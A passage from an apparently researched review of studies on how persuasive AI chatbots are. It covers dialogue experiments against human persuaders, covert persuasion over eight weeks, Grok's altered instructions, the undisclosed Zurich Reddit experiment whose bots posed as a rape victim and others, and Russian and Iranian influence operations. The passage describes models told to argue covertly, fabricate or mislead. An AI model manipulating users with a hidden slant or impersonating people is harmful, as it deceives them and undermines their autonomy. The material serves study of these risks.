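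To look for a reason, researchers had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations on ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers had no association with changes of opinion. Suggesting a concrete action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest positive association, and GPT-5 did this unusually often when it had only the plain instruction. Rebutting the user was associated with smaller changes. These associations don't show cause and effect, since a chatbot may suggest a petition because the user has already changed their mind, and may rebut a user who is already resisting persuasion.

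The ratings also measured how prominent sources and numbers were, not how many claims the chatbot made, so they do not test information density directly. The choice of issues could explain part of the disagreement too. Most Americans have heard the arguments about the minimum wage many times, whereas a chatbot could tell people something new about many of the 707 British issues. It seems safe to conclude that information is a large part of what makes these conversations persuasive, but that telling a model to supply more of it does not reliably make the model more persuasive.

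### Conspiracy beliefs and other misconceptions

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether evidence can persuade people who believe in conspiracy theories, who are often thought to be unmoved by it. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed in and their reasons for believing it. A chatbot then argued against the theory with evidence that addressed those reasons. Belief in the theory fell, and the reduction lasted for months.

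The result fits the findings on information. A believer may know many details that a friend or a journalist can't answer on the spot, but a language model can address each one. The result does not seem to depend on people trusting a machine more than a person. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite later work by Boissin and colleagues in which the dialogues worked about equally well when participants thought they were talking with a human.

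A language model does persuade people less, though, when they think it is biased against them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 for three rounds about an economic misconception they held. The conversations corrected the misconceptions, but the correction was 28% smaller when people first saw a short message that the model was biased against their party. Politicians who attack a chatbot as partisan could therefore weaken its influence on their supporters, whether it is correcting misconceptions or spreading them.

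In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, the chatbot argued only against conspiracy theories, so the result does not show that true beliefs have an advantage. A model can also collect details that support a theory and fit them to a person's doubts. Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to fabricate information, and it did not become significantly less persuasive. But it was arguing about policies, where people expect disagreement, and it made hardly any more false claims than before. A chatbot might also strengthen a conspiracy belief without being told to. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 validated users' doubts, and agreement may be enough to convince someone who already suspects a plot.

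## How AI persuasion compares with human persuaders, and whether people act on it

Early studies found little difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined seven of them, with 17,422 participants, and found an average gap of 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Five of the seven tested models from the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generations. In later experiments, with newer models and better-paid human opponents, the models have mostly been more persuasive.

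### Laypeople, canvassers and champion debaters

The most demanding comparison so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and other institutions. They ran three experiments on opinions and one on donations between October 2025 and May 2026. In the opinion experiments, 4,055 people discussed British policy proposals by text with a partner who argued for them, without knowing whether the partner was a person or a model. The median conversation had six turns and took 14 minutes. As in the earlier British experiments, effects are in points on a 0 to 100 scale, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

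The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All were told to supply information, the instruction that had worked best in earlier experiments. They competed with four groups of people. The first was a representative sample of laypeople. The second was gifted amateurs, whom the researchers found by holding a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and inviting back roughly the top tenth. The third was canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The fourth was debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions.

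| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | Chose the issues, 8 paid hours of research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |

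The best tenth of the laypeople won £10 each. In the other groups, the top four won between £250 and £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus averaging a little over £8 per conversation, based on how their effect compared with the AI's.

The margin of error on each lead is about 1.5 points, so the models clearly beat every group. They were also ahead on all ten issues. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person, depending on the group.

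The researchers found no sign that the group averages hid any outstanding individuals. The highest individual estimate, for a debater, was 9.9 points, while the models averaged 13.9 in the same experiments. Because nobody held enough conversations for a precise measurement, the researchers had adjusted each person's estimate toward the group average. This adjustment could understate the score of an exceptional persuader, but without it, only three of 318 estimates were significantly above the models' average, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance.

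### Coaching the debaters and slowing the models

People have improved at board games by studying the programs that beat them. The researchers tried the same with 43 of the debaters. In two four-hour sessions, the debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view. They could also look up what the AI would have written at any point.

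After coaching, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance, and the AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 4.6 points in the table are lower than 6.0 because they use the models' average over all three experiments.)

In the first experiment, a debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while a model produced 294 words in under a second. In the second, the researchers held some of the models to the debaters' pace and length. These models tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.6.

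Per word, the models were no more persuasive than well-prepared champion debaters. They may have been slightly less so, because people stayed in conversation with them for longer and therefore read more from them. A slowed model wrote about 350 words per conversation (6.4 turns of 55 words), compared with about 280 for a coached debater (4.7 turns of 59 words). An unrestricted model wrote about 1,900. The result explains the models' lead but does not reduce it in practice, because an operator has no reason to restrict a model in this way.

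Slowing the models also cut the number of fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. People then rated the models' arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, by about 12 points out of 100 in each case. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood fell about half as much. This fits the earlier findings on information density. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people's suspicion that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

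Typing gives a language model an advantage over a person. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, but people speak at roughly 150, and a model that spoke would have to keep to a similar pace. The model's lead might therefore shrink a great deal on the phone or at the door, where canvassers normally work. The experiments also prevented people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, both of which campaign staff could do. All the persuaders were strangers, and a friend or family doctor might do better.

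Most of the effect also wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. A campaign would therefore gain most from conversations held shortly before a vote.

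### Steering people to right and wrong answers

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested persuasion with quiz questions. Unlike policy questions, these have correct answers, so the results can show whether persuasion left people better informed. In the main experiment, 888 people answered ten questions with two options each and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader. Persuaders were randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

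Claude was better than paid human persuaders at leading people to both right and wrong answers. People working alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly. When persuaders argued for the right answers, accuracy rose to 82.4% with Claude and 78.0% with humans. When they argued for the wrong answers, it fell to 55.1% with Claude and 62.4% with humans.

In net terms, Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that people working alone got wrong (12.2 out of 29.8 points) and turned about 22% of their right answers wrong (15.1 out of 70.2 points). The harm was larger in points because people working alone gave far more right answers than wrong ones. The truth kept some advantage, even though the rules banned quiz takers from looking anything up.

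Claude's lead over human persuaders also shrank with use. On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often, but the rate fell by about 1 point with each further question. Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. People who remained confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice less often afterwards, in 60.5% of cases instead of 72.6%. Human persuaders saw no such drop. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a deceptive chatbot becomes less persuasive when people talk to it again.

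In a follow-up experiment, another model, DeepSeek v3, was not clearly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders from the first experiment, although it too was better than they were at misleading people. Not every model of that generation therefore had a clear overall advantage over motivated laypeople.

### Against campaign advertisements

Campaigns reach voters mostly through advertisements, so advertisements are a more realistic standard of comparison than debaters. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues showed some participants a video of 30 to 60 seconds in which a person argued for lower tuition fees for immigrants without legal status. It raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated video. Conversations with a chatbot raised it by 20.3 points on average across four chatbots. The video therefore had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation,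 which typically lasted seven turns and included about 600 words from the chatbot.

The comparison on the minimum wage is weaker because a technical fault displayed a blank page instead of the video. The researchers instead used a figure from Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. An advertisement in that study had moved opinions by 9.7 points. Adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants reduced this to 5.9, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The chatbots were more persuasive either way, but the adjustment nearly doubles the gap, from 3.9 points to 7.7.

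The earlier study had found chatbots and campaign videos about equally persuasive. In their 2026 paper, Chen and colleagues attribute the change to more capable models, but the conversations had also changed. In the earlier study's second experiment, the chatbot wrote a median of 281 words and had instructions to listen and show compassion. The newer chatbots wrote 614 words and had instructions simply to persuade or to supply information. If the amount of text matters as much as the test with slowed models suggests, longer messages could account for part of the improvement.

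The earlier study also estimated that persuading one voter, including the cost of getting voters' attention, would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 by conventional means. The researchers still judged conventional campaigning much easier to expand, because few voters can be drawn into a conversation with a chatbot.

### Candidates in three elections

Opinions of well-known candidates are usually harder to change than opinions on policy. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., *Nature*, December 2025) tested whether chatbots could change voters' opinions of candidates. Two months before the 2024 US election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

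*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. A pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people) moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift was among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs.

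A plausible explanation is that chatbots have less to add when voters already know a lot. Americans had heard about Trump for years, but few had probably thought much about the psychedelics measure. People who knew less about politics were also easier to persuade. The countries differ in many other ways, though, and the experiments can't separate these causes.

Waldron describes the shift among likely Trump voters as roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. This comparison has the same weakness as the minimum-wage one, because the figures for advertisements come from other experiments with other participants. David Rand, a senior author of the *Nature* paper, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect", though larger than one would expect from advertisements. About a third of the American effect remained a month later, according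 to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

Rand says in News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, reported a change in how they intended to vote. These are stated intentions, which people can change again before election day. Participants also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the results don't show what a chatbot with a hidden purpose could do.

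### Donations and petitions

In the final experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants talked about the charity Save the Children with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model increased it by 21.3 pence. The model persuaded somewhat more people to give than the fundraisers did, but most of the difference came from larger gifts. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered a new £1 bonus and detected no remaining effect from either kind of conversation.

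Language models may be more persuasive than people even without a fast conversation. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two studies in which donation appeals written by language models outperformed appeals written by people.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, used real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of farm animals. A signature counted only if the person entered a name and email address on a separate website. After an average of seven minutes with a model, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group in the first experiment (8,000 participants) and 19.7 points more likely in the second (9,950 participants). The models were instructed not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. On Susser and colleagues' account, that concealment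 alone makes the influence manipulative.

The researchers found no evidence that the chatbots that changed the most minds also collected the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero, but with so few conditions, a moderate correlation of 0.5 can't be ruled out in either experiment. The strategies also had similar effects on signing, which left little variation to explain.

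The instruction to supply information provides better evidence that changing minds and prompting action are different tasks. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but increased signing no more than they did. In the second, it was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for collecting signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies added 23.7.

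Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who had. A check suggested that this was not just because supporters' ratings had little room to rise. A supporter may need only a push to sign, whereas a sceptic can become less hostile to a cause and still refuse. If this exploratory result holds up, studies of opinion change miss much of how a chatbot could help a campaign by mobilising people who already agree with it.

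Akbulut and colleagues found that the effect on action also depends on the subject. They had 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India either talk with Gemini 3 Pro or read one-sided information cards. The conversations led more people than the cards did to sign a petition in the policy task and to invest a bonus in the finance task, but did not detectably increase donations to a civic group or purchases of a food supplement. In the policy task, telling the model to use tactics such as fear and guilt raised the share of replies containing them from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not increase the number of signatures.

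All these experiments paid their participants, and few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for 14 minutes without being paid. If one in twenty of the people a campaign contacted did so, a 12.9-point effect on them would average about 0.6 points across everyone contacted.

The actions also required little time or money. Signing a petition takes a minute or two, and the donations came out of a £1 bonus that participants had just been offered. In its earlier work for Save the Children, the fundraisers' firm had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Nobody has yet shown that a chatbot would raise sums like that better than the firm's canvassers.

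## Whether AI persuasion works in ordinary use

Outside paid experiments, people mostly use chatbots for help with things other than politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much a chatbot with a hidden political aim can change such users' political views.

### The eight-week experiment

The researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and file upload, much like commercial chatbots, and ran it on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For four weeks, participants got used to the chatbot through paid tasks such as planning a trip.

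In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For 1,422 of them, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone without conditions. The chatbot was to do this in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally, for example when the user asked about jobs or taxes. Another 1,106 used the same chatbot without this instruction. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but during the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view of UBI. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

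Velez and colleagues chose UBI to make persuasion easy, because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money. Even so, after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered the topic. The researchers then added an economic news story to the daily digest and suggested questions about the economy to the home page for users in all three groups. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned UBI to 60% of the covert group. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken 11 more weeks.

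The table shows how far each treatment moved people toward the side the chatbot argued for, with 95% uncertainty intervals in brackets. The yes-or-no item was about a payment of $1,500 a month.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Three-question index (SD) | 0.034 (just under 0 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Yes-or-no item (pp) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

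The evidence that covert persuasion worked at all is weak. The effect on the index is statistically significant only on the one-sided test the researchers had planned. None of the seven weekly surveys before the final one detected an effect. The evidence that the effect was small is much stronger, since even the upper end of the interval is less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

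### Why the covert effect was so small

Many users never met the topic, which pulls down the average. As in the tram example, dividing the assignment effect by the share reached corrects for this, if the instruction had no effect on the rest:

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.06 SD for each person reached.

This is still about a sixth of 0.36, so missed exposure explains only a small part of the tenfold gap. Velez and colleagues also did a stricter calculation that counted only people with whom the chatbot had argued its assigned side, since it sometimes mentioned UBI without doing so. Assignment raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 SD for each of them.

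The main reason for the remaining gap is most likely that the covert arguments were brief and made in passing. In a typical covert conversation about UBI, the sentences that named it totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. This probably understates the difference, because a chatbot discussing only UBI can argue in many sentences that don't name it. The arguments against UBI were especially mild and often began by granting its benefits. They moved people by 0.022 SD, compared with 0.057 SD for the arguments in favour.

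More frequent persuasion did not seem to increase the effect. The researchers replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would have an opportunity to persuade them. The third of users with the most predicted opportunities had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the effect was no larger in the first group.

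Timing probably accounts for some of the tenfold gap as well. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas a user in the covert group might have read the argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.14 SD per person reached. That figure is only suggestive, because people's own choice of topics determined who was in this group. Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned second survey, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's 0.36 SD effect would have lasted. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. At that rate, 0.36 would fall to about 0.14, roughly twice the overall covert effect per person reached.

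### Whether surveys overstate the danger

Survey experiments seem to overstate how much a widely used chatbot following a hidden instruction could persuade its average user. Advertisements, too, probably persuade people less in ordinary life than in surveys. In 2025 Chen and colleagues asked twelve academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube ad, and the median answer was 14%.

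Politics is also a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. On the experimental platform, about 0.7% of conversations during the eight weeks were about the 2026 midterm elections, and 0.04% were about abortion. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when 0.51% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in 0.01%.

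A company that tried to create more openings for persuasion would risk annoying its customers. Users in the covert group were 0.13 SD more likely than those in the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it. They didn't send fewer messages, but they were paid to use the chatbot, so this is weak evidence about whether paying customers would stay.

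In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon also expects AI persuasion to have no significant effect on election results in the near future, and worries more about a slow loss of trust in institutions.

The results of this one experiment may not generalise far, because it tested a single issue and a deliberately restrained instruction. The researchers did not train the models to persuade or have the chatbot draw on biased sources when it argued about UBI, but a determined company could do both. Participants also knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material, which may have put them on guard. However, the choice of issue, the payments and the added economic prompts made persuasion easier than it would normally be. It is hard to say which set of differences matters more.

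A small effect can still matter when it reaches enough people. Suppose two million voters use the same chatbot and half of them oppose a ballot measure that its owner favours. A 1-point shift among the opponents would be 10,000 votes, which could decide a close contest. But the estimate is too imprecise to rely on, because the interval for the yes-or-no item runs from a slight backfire to the equivalent of 37,000 votes. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choices at under one percentage point and note that shifts of that size can matter a great deal in close races. Covert persuasion by a chatbot may therefore have an effect similar in size to that of advertising, although voters can see an advertisement.

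### Campaigns that start the conversation

A campaign can bring up politics before voters do. In the 2026 midterms, a growing number of US campaigns used language models to hold text-message conversations with voters, according to *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026). Campaigns give the model approved material and use it to answer questions, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. According to a Republican strategist in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), a person usually writes the first message, and the model takes over if the voter replies.

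The hard part of persuading people with a chatbot is getting them to reply. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%. Chen and colleagues used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to offer people $1 to talk with a chatbot, and 73 of the 8,253 people who saw them, also about 0.9%, sent at least two messages.

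Vendors report somewhat better figures. A partner at Vector Political, which sells such texting, told Javaid that 5% to 10% of people respond, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, between 0.5% and 2% of the people contacted would have a long conversation. The partner also counted 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, or about 1%.

If every one of the 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin had moved as far as participants did in the open conversation about UBI, the average effect on everyone texted would have been

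0.009 × 21 ≈ 0.2 percentage points,

or about 2,100 votes. The true number was probably much lower. Some people may have replied only to ask the sender to stop, and a choice between candidates is harder to change than an opinion on UBI. Taylor won by a wide margin, so the texts are unlikely to have decided anything.

No campaign appears to have published a trial that randomly withheld the texts from some voters and compared how the two groups voted, so these estimates can't be compared with a measured effect. The closest evidence comes from online experiments. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues tested deep canvassing by a language model among 1,108 American adults. It reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations compared with a conversation about smartphones. However, the experiment already had people's attention,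 which the campaigns struggle to get.

### Assistants that lean one way

An AI assistant has many opportunities to persuade when the user chooses the topic. Someone who asks for a summary of the research on a question, or for help with an essay about it, has already invited the assistant to discuss it at length.

Velez and colleagues tested something close to this in July 2026, before the UBI experiment. They paid the 4,423 enrolled participants to discuss social media with a chatbot, after randomly assigning them to one that secretly argued that social media is good for mental health or one that presented both sides. The one-sided chatbot also steered its web searches toward favourable studies and cited them.

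Users of the one-sided chatbot ended up 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to social media, five times the effect of the passing remarks about UBI. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later, and after nine weeks it was too small to distinguish from zero. Users' agreement that scientists consider social media harmful was among the things that changed most. It was 0.19 standard deviations lower during the test and still about 0.1 lower eight weeks later. The researchers had not registered this test in advance, and the two topics may differ in how easily people change their minds. Still, the result suggests that secrecy did not limit the UBI chatbot's effect, and that a hidden slant can work when the conversation is about the slanted topic itself.

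*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested chatbot persuasion in shopping. Its 2,012 participants chose an e-book from a real catalogue and could then keep it or take $1 instead. When a chatbot could promote sponsored books in any way, 61.2% of people chose one, substantially more than when the sponsored books only got better placement. Promotion by the chatbot remained more effective than placement even when the researchers warned people about it and labelled the books as sponsored. The figure can't be applied to politics, because people looking for something to read usually have weaker preferences than voters and have asked for a recommendation.

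Some voters ask chatbots for political recommendations. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that millions of Americans turn to chatbots for election information, and that chatbots have got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. This is compatible with the tiny shares in Anthropic's data, because a tiny share of an enormous number of conversations is still a lot of people. For them, a slanted answer would be more like the social media test than like a passing remark about UBI.

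### Grok and "white genocide"

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated replies. Grok has a very large audience and answers users publicly on X. The UBI instruction was designed to avoid this kind of irrelevant political comment. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics. Grok supplied them and then went on about attacks on white farmers. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, someone else asked about another player's salary and got an answer that called the genocide claim "highly debated".

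The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's standing instructions, made at about 3:15 that morning Pacific time, had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. SpaceDaily reports that the company promised to publish the instructions, change its review process and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. Two months later Grok was producing extremist material again. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) links that episode to another change in Grok's instructions, which xAI then removed.

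Nobody measured whether the South Africa replies changed anyone's beliefs, and a lecture in answer to a baseball question seems more likely to irritate than to persuade. The episode showed that one edit can change what a chatbot tells all its users, and that the public quickly notices a clumsy edit, but not that it would notice a careful one. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, users would have had much less reason to suspect it. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to show up in a chatbot's answers, so auditors who regularly ask the same questions could notice a change that individual users miss.

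### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment makes them reconsider, they award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted comments there that language models had written.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their preliminary write-up, describes how models drafted 16 replies to each post, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes. Some replies drew only on the post. Others also used the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from their earlier posts. The rest came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

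| Comments | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| Based on the post alone | 17% |
| Personalised | 18% |
| From the model trained on winning comments | 9% |
| Human comments | 3% |

The differences among the AI comments resemble those in the British survey experiments, where personal details added little and imitating successful persuasion did not help. The sixfold lead over humans is harder to interpret, partly because the 3% covers everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who made little effort. However, the personalised comments also outperformed 98% of the forum's most successful regular commenters. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they discarded those later deleted. A delta records a public concession on a forum devoted to changing one's mind, and nobody checked whether the new view lasted. The experiment therefore measured persuasion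 among people who had asked for counterarguments, a small and unusual part of the public.

Some of the success may also have come from lies. The forum's moderators revealed in April 2025 that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. People give a survivor's testimony more weight than an anonymous argument. The researchers reported that no user had said they suspected AI wrote the comments, but Reddit's spam filters eventually hid 21 of the 34 accounts from other users, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of 404 Media's report.

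The forum's members had not consented, and its rules banned AI comments. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that disclosure would have made an important study impossible. They also said they had checked every comment for harm. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler calls the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she has seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether the forum can still serve its purpose if members suspect they are arguing with bots.

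The university's ethics commission had approved the study. After the moderators complained, it gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first declined to block publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit's chief lawyer then said the company was considering legal action, and that the university told the outlet the results would not be published.

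Velez and colleagues show that researchers can study hidden persuasion without deceiving people about being in a study. Their participants agreed in advance that they might see persuasive material, but did not learn the topic or which group they were in.

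## How influence operations use language models

Governments, parties and the firms they hire spread propaganda through disguised accounts like the 34 that the Zurich researchers used on Reddit to test persuasion. Since 2024, AI companies have published reports on customers they caught doing this. In May 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* listed what these customers had asked for: comments and articles in many languages, names and biographies for social media accounts, research, translation, proofreading and help with simple code. In 2026, operators still ask language models for all of this, and now also have them draft campaign plans, staff contracts and reports to their superiors.

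### Three operations exposed in 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian operation whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The Russian operation ran a fake research centre in Latin America called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region. Its supposed head, Mia Clark, did not exist. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators recruited people in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. These employees, rather than a language model, seem to have produced much of what the centre published.

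The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, but they also tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. They used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes two of the fake recordings. In one, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In the other, which appeared during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company said that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny the claim.

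Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. Because these reports discussed pay scales and decisions to hire and fire, OpenAI concluded that the Russian group probably controlled the centre. OpenAI did not name a sponsor, but the operators asked about Politology far more than about any other Russian organisation. Politology is a successor to the influence arm of the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force.

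The Iranian operation invented at least seven journalists and used their names to pitch editors articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles, dated from July 2025 to October 2026, at about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) notes that more appeared after the war between the two countries began in 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles, prepare pitches and draft internal reports. They also had it write batches of comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes or replies. The articles often drew little reaction too, although one outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers. OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a commercial firm with a paying client.

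The third case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). Anthropic banned four accounts whose users had produced content for Russian state media with help from its chatbot, Claude. One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, had Claude turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles, which ran on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and at the news agency RIA Novosti. Other outlets then repeated the stories, so a single claim seemed to have several independent sources. The same user spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025.

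Another user wrote Spanish articles for Sputnik and supplied content to a supposedly independent Telegram channel that presented the Kremlin's views as local commentary. A third, who worked for a state-owned outlet, prepared headlines, captions and voiceover scripts for live television, and at least one of these texts went on air. RT and Sputnik publish under their own names, so much of this work is ordinary propaganda. It became an influence operation when the users disguised the source, as they did with the Telegram channel and the circular confirmation.

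### What changed at each stage

Influence operations now use language models for some of the planning that used to require many staff. Anthropic found three Iranian state propaganda bodies using Claude to write doctrine manuals, design false personas and build databases of targets. One of them also drew up a nine-part programme of influence abroad and plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral. People still decided the campaigns' aims. In a smaller Kenyan operation, the operator had settled the political message, talking points and hashtags before asking Claude for batches of exactly 50 posts.

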